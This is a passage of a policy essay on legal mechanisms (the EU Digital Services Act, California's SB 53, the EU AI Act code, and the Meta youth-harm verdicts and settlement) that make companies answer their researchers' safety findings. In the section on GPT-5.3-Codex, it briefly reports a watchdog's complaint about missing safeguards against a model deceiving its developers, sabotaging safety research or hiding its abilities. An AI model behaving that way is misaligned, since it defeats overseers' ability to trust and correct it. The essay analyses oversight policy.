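| NTSB, to the Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | Full or partial acceptance with a timetable, or refusal with reasons | Poor public rating, report to Congress | About 82% accepted by all recipients (to 2008) |
| Coroners in England and Wales | 56 days | Action with a timetable, or reasons for none | Public list of non-responders | 28% of reports without a reply (Tracker); far fewer officially |
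| PCAOB | 12 months | A repair that satisfies the inspectors | Publication of the criticism | Deficiencies in 39% of audits inspected (2024) |
| Oversight Board | 60 days | A public reply | Public criticism | 34% shown to be at least partly implemented |

None of the recommendations in these systems come from the organisation's own staff. Instagram's researchers, for example, could not have asked the Oversight Board to rule on hiding like counts, because the Board mostly hears appeals about posts.

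### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes "comply or explain" a legal requirement for the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, they must assess the risks their services create, including risks to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They must also assess these risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

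An independent auditor checks the company's compliance at least once a year, at the company's expense. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer questions. Unless the auditor's opinion is fully positive, the audit report must recommend specific measures and a timeframe for them. The company then has one month to adopt an implementation report. For each recommendation, it must explain how it will carry it out, or justify its refusal and describe any alternative. The company must publish both reports and its risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit report, but may leave out confidential information.

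Each company must also have a compliance function independent of its operations. The head of compliance reports directly to the management body, can warn it about risks, and cannot be removed without its approval. This gives the head of compliance better protection than members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group have.

Companies published their first audit reports in late 2024. Many of the overall opinions were negative, but this says less than it seems to, because failing a single obligation is enough to make the whole opinion negative. If a company has 50 obligations and a 98% chance of meeting each one independently, its chance of a clean report is only

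$$0.98^{50} \approx 36\%.$$

The conclusions on individual duties are more informative, but some auditors declined to give a conclusion where the European Commission was already investigating. As a result, the most disputed duties sometimes received no independent opinion. Auditors also had little to compare a risk assessment with, because the law doesn't define how much harm is acceptable. Checking whether a complaint button exists is much easier than judging whether a company has done enough to prevent compulsive use.

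The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about three weeks' revenue. In December 2025 it issued its first such fine, €120 million against X, for misleading users with blue checkmarks and failing to meet its duties on advertising records and researchers' access to data. Breaches of these transparency duties are easier to prove than breaches of the duty to reduce risk.

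The rule on new features had an early success. In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risk that it would be addictive. The Commission opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them within days. That August, TikTok made a legally binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. The case against its main app has taken longer, with the Commission issuing a preliminary finding against the app's design in February 2026, almost two years after it began investigating the company.

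A recommendation from a company's own researcher does not trigger the one-month deadline. It can still matter, because companies must keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years and the Commission can demand them. If a researcher had found that a default setting exposed teenagers to strangers, a risk assessment that left this out would be hard to call diligent. The researcher could also tell the auditor. If the auditor agreed and recommended the same change, the company would have to adopt it or explain publicly why not. The audit helps the researcher only if the auditor asks the right question or somebody is brave enough to raise the subject.

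### California's SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, though they choose most of its contents. They must publish material changes to the framework, with their reasons, within 30 days and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 18 hours' revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the law's strictest duties.

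SB 53 does not require a company to answer a researcher's recommendation, except by giving updates to people who use its internal reporting channel. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended delaying a model and Sam Altman released it anyway, he might still be following the company's framework, in which case there would be no violation to penalize.

A company could commit itself to answering safety recommendations by adding a "comply or explain" rule to its framework. It might promise that executives would answer any safety recommendation about a frontier model in writing within 30 days, and would not release the model until they had. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a large developer that made this promise could be fined for ignoring a recommendation on catastrophic risk. It could later delete the promise, but would have to publish the change and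 justify it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published frameworks, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). With the shorter deadline, the state will learn of incidents sooner, but this would not have helped OpenAI's two employees, who warned about poor monitoring months before there was an incident to report.

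Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and could give outsiders more information than the companies' own publications do. But an audit that only checks whether a company followed its framework will not reveal that the framework itself is weak. For staff, the important question is whether auditors will ask to see the recommendations that executives rejected.

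### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classed as a "High" cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place and had therefore broken both its own policy and the law. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

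OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only when a high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's tests suggested that the model lacked such autonomy, and the Safety Advisory Group agreed.

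Requiring extra safeguards only for autonomous models is sensible in principle, because a model that cannot pursue a goal for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But OpenAI's position has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests, and the Midas Project pointed out that a less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Second, OpenAI could have clarified the wording before the release if it was ambiguous, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found it unambiguous.

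Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. If California treated safety frameworks the same way, developers would have a strong reason to write clearly. If it accepts any reasonable interpretation that a company offers at launch, the law will bind companies with precise rules most tightly and barely bind those with vague ones.

California has not publicly settled the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations or confirm or deny that one existed, and no penalty appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies. He said they need only adopt a plan of their choice, which they can change as needed, and not violate it or lie about it.

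Outsiders made the complaint after comparing two public documents. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's staff recommended the safeguards and were overruled. If that happened, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose it.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

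Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks. They must generally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

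The code comes closer than the American laws to addressing how companies treat internal advice. Under it, signatories should promote a "healthy risk culture", in which staff can challenge decisions about serious risks and are independent enough to assess them without bias. One sign of this culture is that staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports appropriately. This falls well short of a comply-or-explain rule, because "appropriately" sets no deadline and a company could satisfy it by considering a recommendation carefully and saying no. But a regulator could reasonably ask a signatory what happened to its staff's last 20 safety recommendations, and a company that could not answer would have trouble claiming that it acts on them.

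### Bills before Congress

The United States has no equivalent federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions.

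Anthropic has circulated a narrower proposal. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A high threshold protects developers from arbitrary decisions. But an "imminent" risk is hard to show for a technology whose risks are uncertain until somebody uses it, and a researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of disaster within two years would probably not qualify.

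| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Main check on the company | Must it answer a researcher's recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Must follow its published framework | Only if the framework says so, or through the reporting channel |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Published framework, 72-hour incident reports | Not directly |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Annual independent audit | Not directly, though an auditor could ask |
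| EU's AI Act and code | In force | Regulator, fines, outside evaluators | No fixed duty, but signatories should act on internal reports |
| Federal proposals | Not law | Evaluations, power to block a model | Not in the published outlines |

The SAFE AI Act could do the most for a researcher whose advice a company had refused, even though it would not require the company to answer. An evaluator working in the same building might hear about the refusal within days and would report to a government that could stop the release. How well this worked would depend on whether staff could speak freely to the evaluator, which OpenAI's current pilot with outside evaluators does not fully allow.

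## Court orders and liability for ignored findings

No American law required Meta to respond to the researchers who wanted to hide like counts. But a court settlement that Meta agreed to in August 2026 now requires it to hide the counts from teenagers by default, six and a half years after Zuckerberg reviewed the idea. The researchers did not bring the case, but lawyers for the states and other plaintiffs used studies, test results and emails from Meta's staff.

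### How a refusal becomes evidence

Nobody in the United States can sue a company merely for rejecting its researchers' advice. But a plaintiff can use the rejection as evidence for another claim, usually to show that the company knew of a danger, was careless about it or misled the public.

Some laws apply only to people who act knowingly. New Mexico's public nuisance statute, for example, covers "knowingly" creating or maintaining something that injures public health, safety or welfare. A company will struggle to argue that it didn't know the result of its own study.

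Carelessness, or negligence, is a failure to take reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

$$B < PL,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of that harm. Outsiders normally have to estimate all three, but a rejected recommendation often comes with the company's own figures. For private teenage accounts, Meta had estimated both how many users Instagram would lose and how many unwanted interactions the change would prevent. A jury would still have to decide how bad an unwanted message is. The recommendation also helps to show that a safer design was possible, because somebody at the company had already described it.

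To prove deception, a plaintiff compares what the company knew with what it told people. Meta's 2021 post about the Take a Break reminder, for example, was accurate but left out how few teenagers had turned it on. Consumer protection laws often treat a misleading omission like a false statement.

American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent before it, because that would discourage companies from making such improvements. This rule doesn't cover proposals that the company rejected before the injury.

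A company's refusal to follow its researchers' recommendations is evidence, but it does not establish liability by itself. Amazon won its case in Washington State even though its own researchers had linked the pace of work to injuries. The judge had heard testimony that their study was flawed.

### The verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles

New Mexico's case against Meta went to a jury first, from 2 February to 24 March 2026. The jurors had to decide whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misrepresenting or leaving out the risks of its platforms. To count the violations, they estimated how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if informed. They arrived at 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty for each:

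$$75{,}000 \times \$5{,}000 = \$375\text{ million}.$$

Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Pay $942 Million, Overhaul Youth Protections* reports that the jury also found Meta's violations wilful. Instagram averaged about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico between 2018 and 2024, so the jury evidently did not accept that every teenager would have used the platforms regardless.

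In the same week, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of the young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70% of the total. California allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, approved it or knowingly disregarded the danger. A warning therefore helps a plaintiff seeking punitive damages much more if it reached Mosseri or Zuckerberg than if it stopped at a researcher's manager.

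Meta's $4.2 million share of the award equals about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue. But individuals and school districts have brought thousands of similar lawsuits (EPIC, *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms*, 2026). If 3,000 plaintiffs each won as much from Meta, it would owe $12.6 billion. They could not rely on the first verdict alone, though, because each would have to prove their own injury and its cause.

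### The ruling that Meta's platforms are a public nuisance

In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court heard the second half of the state's case against Meta without a jury. The state argued that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory, which they argued a court may order to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta in his *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), treating Facebook and Instagram as the factory, and psychological harm and the sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

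Much of his evidence on what Meta knew came from its own staff:

- A report from 2018 described autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like", according to several witnesses.
- In June 2019 Meta found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers.
- A May 2020 presentation, drawing on nearly 80 of Meta's studies, explained that the immature part of a teenager's brain governs judgement and planning. It also linked fewer notifications to less time spent in the app.
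- In August 2022 researchers reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users behaved in ways associated with problematic use.

These documents show that Meta knew about the risks, but not that it could have avoided them. On that point, Biedscheid relied partly on Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, who testified that Meta could give safety and well-being more weight in its ranking and judge changes over longer periods. Meta's staff had recommended some such changes years earlier.

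Biedscheid also found that Meta's public enforcement reports did not properly disclose the risks. An expert for the state said the reports measured how well Meta detected problems instead of how many problems teenagers had. Béjar had made much the same complaint to Zuckerberg in 2021.

The finding that social media caused the harm is easier to dispute. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that 21% of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. Such estimates commonly use the formula

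$$A = \frac{x}{1 + x},$$

where $A$ is the share of cases due to the exposure and $x$ is the extra risk it adds across the whole population, relative to the risk without it. A value of 21% for $A$ requires an $x$ of about 0.27. If half of that extra risk arose because unhappy teenagers spend more time online, $x$ would be 0.13 and the share would fall to about 12%. Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the state's survey, but a single survey can't easily show which came first. Meta's experts said that the research did not definitively establish cause. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including what doctors and teachers had seen.

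Meta also argued that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, protected it. The state had anticipated this argument and deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice. Biedscheid agreed that the claim was about Meta's design choices. The distinction matters for rejected recommendations because a default setting or a like counter is the company's own work, not something users post.

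Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the jury's $375 million. Treatment accounts for $420 million, or 74% of the fund. The state's expert had wanted a 15-year programme, but Biedscheid chose a shorter period because he thought the longer one would pay for harms that did not yet exist.

He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. PBS (2026) reported that these measures would apply only in New Mexico, that Meta had no deadline for introducing them and that Meta would appeal. The limit averages three hours a day, but a teenager could use the apps for six hours a day for 15 days before reaching it. On appeal, Meta will probably do better with its legal arguments than with its criticism of Ward, because higher courts usually defer to a trial judge on the facts.

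### What Meta agreed to with the other states

On 26 August 2026, twenty days after Biedscheid's ruling, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general, including those of most of the other states, while denying the allegations (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The states' investigation had followed The Wall Street Journal's 2021 reports about what Meta knew, according to PBS. They sued in October 2023, and a trial of four states' claims opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, notes that the public loses out because Zuckerberg will not testify in Oakland.

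The settlement is a consent judgment, which the court enters as an order and can punish Meta for breaking. *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), filed by state attorneys general and Meta, sets out the legal test. The judge must find the agreement fair, reasonable, equitable and consistent with the law and public policy, but she does not have to decide whether two hours a day is the right limit for a teenager. According to the motion, the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, with technical experts involved.

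Several of the terms resemble what Meta's staff had proposed or studied. The right-hand column draws on JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), except for the entry on private accounts.

| What staff proposed or found | What Meta did at first | Position since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hide like counts (2020) | Made it an optional setting in 2021 | Hidden by default for teenagers |
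| Keep the ban on cosmetic-surgery filters (2019–20) | Lifted the ban but stopped promoting the filters | Restrictions on certain appearance-altering filters |
| Make teenagers' accounts private by default (2019) | Deferred it for most of five years | Already Meta's policy under Teen Accounts (2024) |
| Turn on break reminders by default for younger teenagers | Left them optional | Two-hour daily limit across Facebook and Instagram |
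| 7.4% of teenagers used Instagram when most people sleep (2022) | Offered Quiet Mode as an option | Restricted access from midnight to 6 a.m. |

The lawsuit may also have encouraged Meta to introduce the private accounts. When Meta launched Teen Accounts in September 2024, it had already been negotiating with the states for at least a few weeks.

Meta ended up with a much stricter rule on time limits than its staff had asked for. They wanted a reminder that teenagers could dismiss, but Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes daily limits that teenagers can't turn off. If Meta had accepted the reminder in 2021, the states might still have demanded the stricter limits, but Meta would have had several years of data on whether reminders worked.

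Meta says the new limits will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them, because teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". That is partly self-interest, but the concern is reasonable. Suppose a teenager spends three hours a day on Meta's apps. The limit removes one hour, and if 60% of that hour goes to other apps, total use falls by only 24 minutes. If 30% of such teenagers also avoid the limit by passing as adults, the average fall is

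$$60 \times 0.4 \times 0.7 \approx 17\text{ minutes}.$$

According to PPC Land, New Jersey's attorney general announced that Meta would pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion. The $5 billion difference depends on conditions that, PBS reports, include Meta's two rivals adopting the same measures and paying the same amount between them.

Fortune (2026) reported that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, considers the deal weaker than what his state won. He is clearly right about the money. New Mexico's $942 million comes to about $450 for each of its 2.1 million or so people. The settlement covers at least 300 million people, and even the maximum is no more than $57 each. But New Mexico may lose some or all of its award on appeal, while the other states gave up the chance of a larger sum for a more certain one. Their two-hour limit is also tighter than New Mexico's, which allows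 an average of three hours.

### The auditor

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, with access to relevant data, systems, records and staff. Fairplay's testers, who used dummy accounts, had far less access. The auditor could find out how many teenagers reach the two-hour limit, how many get round it and whether they spend less time on the apps afterwards. The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general, and the public gets summaries.

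The auditor's access does not extend to privileged material, such as confidential requests for legal advice. This exception is normal, but it matters at a company whose researchers have complained about lawyers interfering with their work. Sending a survey to a lawyer does not make the answers privileged. Still, a company can label too many documents as privileged, and a dispute over them may take months to resolve.

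The auditor drafts each report before making it final. This lets a company correct mistakes or argue for softer language. The states could guard against such softening by keeping the drafts and asking the auditor to explain any finding missing from the final report.

The judgment also protects staff who speak to the auditor, so a Meta researcher who knows that the night-time block is failing can tell someone with the access to check. OpenAI's staff have less freedom to talk to the outside evaluators in the company's pilot.

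Meta's history is a reason not to expect too much from auditors, who can miss what a company's employees already know if they rely too much on the company's description of its controls. A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Facebook to commission regular outside assessments of its privacy controls. The accounting firm PwC found the controls effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned during that time that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users.

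### Where the judgment is loose

The judgment gives Meta a "reasonable time period" to revise some policies. This is better than a promise to improve "over time", because a judge can decide what is reasonable. But American courts generally hold a party in contempt only when the order clearly forbade what it did. If Meta takes nine months over a revision the states expected in three, it can argue that nine was reasonable, and a judge who sees a fair doubt should not hold it in contempt. A fixed date would remove most of this uncertainty. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) says Meta will make its main changes "within months", so the vagueness matters more for later revisions.

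Some of the auditor's advice is not binding, which is defensible because an auditor can be wrong about how to design an app. The EU's Digital Services Act handles such advice better by requiring a company that rejects an auditor's recommendation to publish its reasons.

The audit's oddest gap is that it does not cover the judgment's ban on Meta making misleading claims about safety. The auditor will have the figures needed to check a claim like the one about Take a Break, but the states will have to catch misleading claims themselves. They might narrow the gap by asking Meta to publish the adoption rate whenever it advertises a safety feature.

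The order lasts ten years, but Fortune reports that the auditor will check compliance for the first five. If nothing replaces the audits after that, the states will depend on complaints, leaks and their own investigations. The judgment includes a process for settling disputes, and the courts can enforce it for the full ten years.

Some critics think the states obtained too much. Jackson describes a concern that the Constitution would have barred a legislature or court from imposing some of these concessions. A company may agree to limits that a government could not force on it, so the objection is unlikely to help Meta escape the deal. TikTok and YouTube have made no such agreement and could raise the objection if the states sued to impose the same terms on them.

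### When directors are liable

Most damages come out of a company's funds, and so ultimately from its shareholders. Under the law of Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, shareholders can sometimes sue the directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Delaware courts developed this duty of oversight in the 1996 *Caremark* case and confirmed it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006.

A shareholder has to prove that the directors acted in bad faith, and carelessness is not enough. The directors must either have made no real effort to set up a system for bringing serious legal risks to the board's attention, or have had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Before getting access to most of the evidence, the shareholder must usually also persuade the court that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue its own members.

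The best-known successful claim followed a 2015 listeria outbreak that killed three people and was linked to the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no regular process for discussing food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed. Under the ruling, directors can't always protect themselves by not hearing about a problem. In 2023 a Delaware court held that senior officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, so an executive who suppresses a researcher's warning may be liable even if the board never sees it.

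The duty mainly concerns breaches of the law. Directors who knowingly accept a lawful harm to users in return for growth have probably made a business decision, which judges rarely second-guess. A shareholder would therefore have had little chance of winning a claim over the 2020 refusal to hide like counts.

Meta's shareholders had a stronger case over privacy. They alleged that Zuckerberg, Sandberg and other directors had let Facebook violate the FTC's 2012 order, which led to a $5 billion penalty in 2019. They sought about $8 billion for the company. The trial began in July 2025, and the defendants settled for $190 million on its second day, before Zuckerberg testified. The settlement was only about 2.4% of the claim, but it was very large for a type of lawsuit that usually fails.

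The earlier order had made failing to protect privacy a breach of the law, and the 2026 judgment does the same for several of Meta's safety features. If the board did nothing after learning in 2028 that the night-time block did not work, shareholders would have a much stronger claim than they had over like counts. Similarly, California's SB 53 now requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

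### Are courts too slow?

Bansal and Hendrix quote James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, who called the settlement "proof that the prospect of paying real money works". Meta settled in August 2026, during a trial and soon after losing in New Mexico, so the threat of a verdict plainly influenced it. That threat evidently had less influence on the executives' decision in 2020.

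The delay helps to explain the difference. Suppose a company expects a 30% chance of having to pay $1 billion over a refusal, and discounts future payments at 10% a year, so that $1.10 due in a year counts the same as $1 today. If it would have to pay in six and a half years, the threat is worth

$$\frac{0.3 \times \$1\text{ billion}}{1.1^{6.5}} \approx \$161\text{ million}$$

to it now. If the case would be over in a year, the figure would be $273 million. Individual executives may discount the risk even more steeply, because they can leave. Sandberg and Clegg had both left Meta by the time it settled.

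The delay harms users more than it harms Meta. Someone who was 13 when Zuckerberg reviewed the like counts in February 2020 was an adult before Meta had to hide them from teenagers. The minimum payment of $12.1 billion, about 22 days of Meta's revenue at the 2025 rate, may fund useful services, but it can't change what that person experienced as a teenager.

Lawsuits forced executives to answer questions under oath, let outsiders read internal documents, and led Meta to accept limits that it cannot drop when they hurt engagement. Years of internal argument had not achieved this, and a company's researchers rarely can by themselves.

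A court can act before trial by issuing a temporary order called a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff usually has to show that she is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. The company's internal research could help her show both, but outsiders seldom have it when they first go to court. They normally get it through discovery, which accounts for much of the delay before trial.

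## Whether binding rules discourage research

The states and school districts that sued Meta built much of their case from research that Meta had paid for. Executives at other companies may conclude that doing less research would be safer. If so, the lawsuits and laws meant to protect people could leave everyone knowing less about what harms users.

A written finding of harm can cost a company money in two ways. Plaintiffs can use it to prove that the company knew about the harm, and some laws require a company that knows about a danger to act. Users seldom discover the harm themselves, because a teenager who feels worse cannot tell whether an app is responsible. A company that considers only its own costs may therefore do better by not studying the harm. A rule that made executives answer every safety recommendation could discourage research further, since a company with fewer researchers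 would have fewer recommendations to answer.

COPPA, the American law on children's online privacy, can give companies a reason not to find out how old their users are. A service aimed at the general public needs a parent's consent to collect data from a child under 13 only if it has "actual knowledge" of the child's age. A company that investigates its users' ages may therefore take on duties that a competitor avoids by not investigating.

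But research also helps a company make products that people like and fix faults before they become expensive, and courts can hold a company responsible for dangers it should have known about. Most of the public evidence on whether these reasons to do research outweigh the reasons to avoid it comes from Meta.

### Meta's virtual-reality research

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers told Congress and two federal regulators that the company had suppressed research on harm to children, much of it in virtual reality (VR), according to Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents them. Two of the researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Savage had led Meta's research on young VR users.

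In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage alleges that Meta's lawyers rejected topics as too "sensitive" or "risky", including the kinds of harm children experienced in VR. She says they also edited survey questions, removed information from reports and controlled who could read them. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn says lawyers told him that some studies could not go ahead because having the data would be risky for Meta. A letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025) describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, bullying and eating disorders. According to the whistleblowers, researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead to talk of dieting or body image.

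Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they were based on selectively leaked documents, Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025) reports. The company said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people and, since the start of 2022, had approved nearly 180 studies on issues including youth safety and well-being. It also said its lawyers only gave advice and never edited results.

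The whistleblowers had not alleged a blanket ban, and Sattizahn says they carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. The number of studies doesn't settle the dispute, because a company can approve 180 and still refuse the few most likely to find something serious. The senators asked Meta for every proposal about minors that went through the protocol, with the reasons for any refusal or change, which would be much better evidence.

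In an interview in Germany, a teenager said that strangers in VR had made sexual advances to his brother, who was under ten. The researchers say Meta made them erase the evidence. Meta replied that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. Savage says that the boys' mother had consented, and that the privacy laws did not apply because nobody had interviewed the younger child or recorded identifying details. She is probably right about COPPA, the US children's privacy law, but European law also covers information that other people provide about an identifiable child. Meta may have had a real reason to be cautious, though it could have kept an anonymous note of what had happened.

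Another dispute concerns Project Horton, Savage's proposed study of how to establish VR users' ages. Meta approved the study and then dropped it, saying it was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their dates of birth. Savage says the controls were already available when Meta approved the study. Asking for a date of birth is also a poor substitute, since 57.5% of teenagers on Meta's headsets lied about their age, according to an internal document cited by the senators.

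Fear of the law may not have been the main reason for dropping Horton. Sattizahn says a research director told him that with better data on age, Meta would probably have to remove many accounts and lose engagement. Meta would have had that reason not to collect the data even if nobody could sue it.

### Zuckerberg's email about Apple

On 15 September 2021, the day after The Wall Street Journal published Meta's findings about Instagram and teenage girls, Mark Zuckerberg emailed senior colleagues to ask whether Meta should "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of a Verge article, quotes the email, which became public in New Mexico's lawsuit. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple did not seem to study such problems and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought Meta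 attracted more criticism partly because it reported more child sexual abuse material, which made the problem look worse on its platforms.

9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* goes further than the quoted passages. Zuckerberg raised the possibility of a change, but he also wrote that Meta deserved praise for studying these problems. Javier Olivan, a vice president, replied that continuing was "the responsible thing to do", though he suggested limiting the work to issues with a clear correlation to the use of Meta's products. That limit would be awkward to apply, because a company often has to study an issue to find out whether it correlates with product use. David Ginsberg, another vice president, largely agreed with Olivan and thought internal research was important for making a good product.

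Executives then considered several options, including disbanding the teams that studied sensitive topics and hiring outsiders when necessary, but chose to centralise the teams instead. So the email shows that Zuckerberg saw an advantage in knowing less, but not that Meta stopped its research.

Weaker laws would not have addressed his complaint, which was about the press, but a rule that applied to the whole industry might have. If Apple, YouTube and Snap had to run the same survey of harm as Meta and publish the results, Meta would no longer look worse just because it had done more to find harm.

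### The slides for Mosseri

Lawsuits played a much clearer part in July 2023, when Instagram's well-being team was preparing slides for Mosseri and Max Eulenstein, Instagram's head of product. At least six company lawyers were editing the slides while staff discussed them in a chat. According to MLex, the lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate.

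Francesco Fogu, a design director, wrote that the edits "could change the outcome of the discussions". His colleague Meagan Palatino guessed that the lawyers did not want a paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify. She also copied an instruction from an in-house lawyer to get the slides "buttoned up" so that they created no litigation risk for Eulenstein or Mosseri.

The law gave them some reason to do this, because a warning that reaches senior executives can expose a company to punitive damages in California. So a rule meant to punish executives who ignore warnings can encourage staff to keep warnings from them. In this case the research was done, but the people who could act on it may have received a weaker version.

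Fogu testified that if figures were removed from the beginning of the presentation, the team made sure to include them later, and that the meetings led to Teen Accounts. If he is right, the edits did less damage than the team feared. Mosseri told the jury that he had not known about the chat and that he had never encouraged people to bring him less information.

Judges have disagreed about whether outsiders may see such advice. Legal privilege does not cover communications that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025) applied this exception to four documents from 2022 and 2023, one of which appears to be the chat about Mosseri's slides. Judge Yvonne Williams found that lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" research while Meta was facing lawsuits. She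 found probable cause to think that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, but did not decide whether it had committed fraud. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Two California courts reviewed the same documents in January 2026 and rejected the exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes one court as reasoning that versions from before and after the advice still existed. The Chamber also argues that lawyers routinely stop employees from presenting speculation as the company's conclusion. That is a good reason to correct a careless sentence, but it does little to justify removing an accurate statistic from slides meant for the person who runs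 the product.

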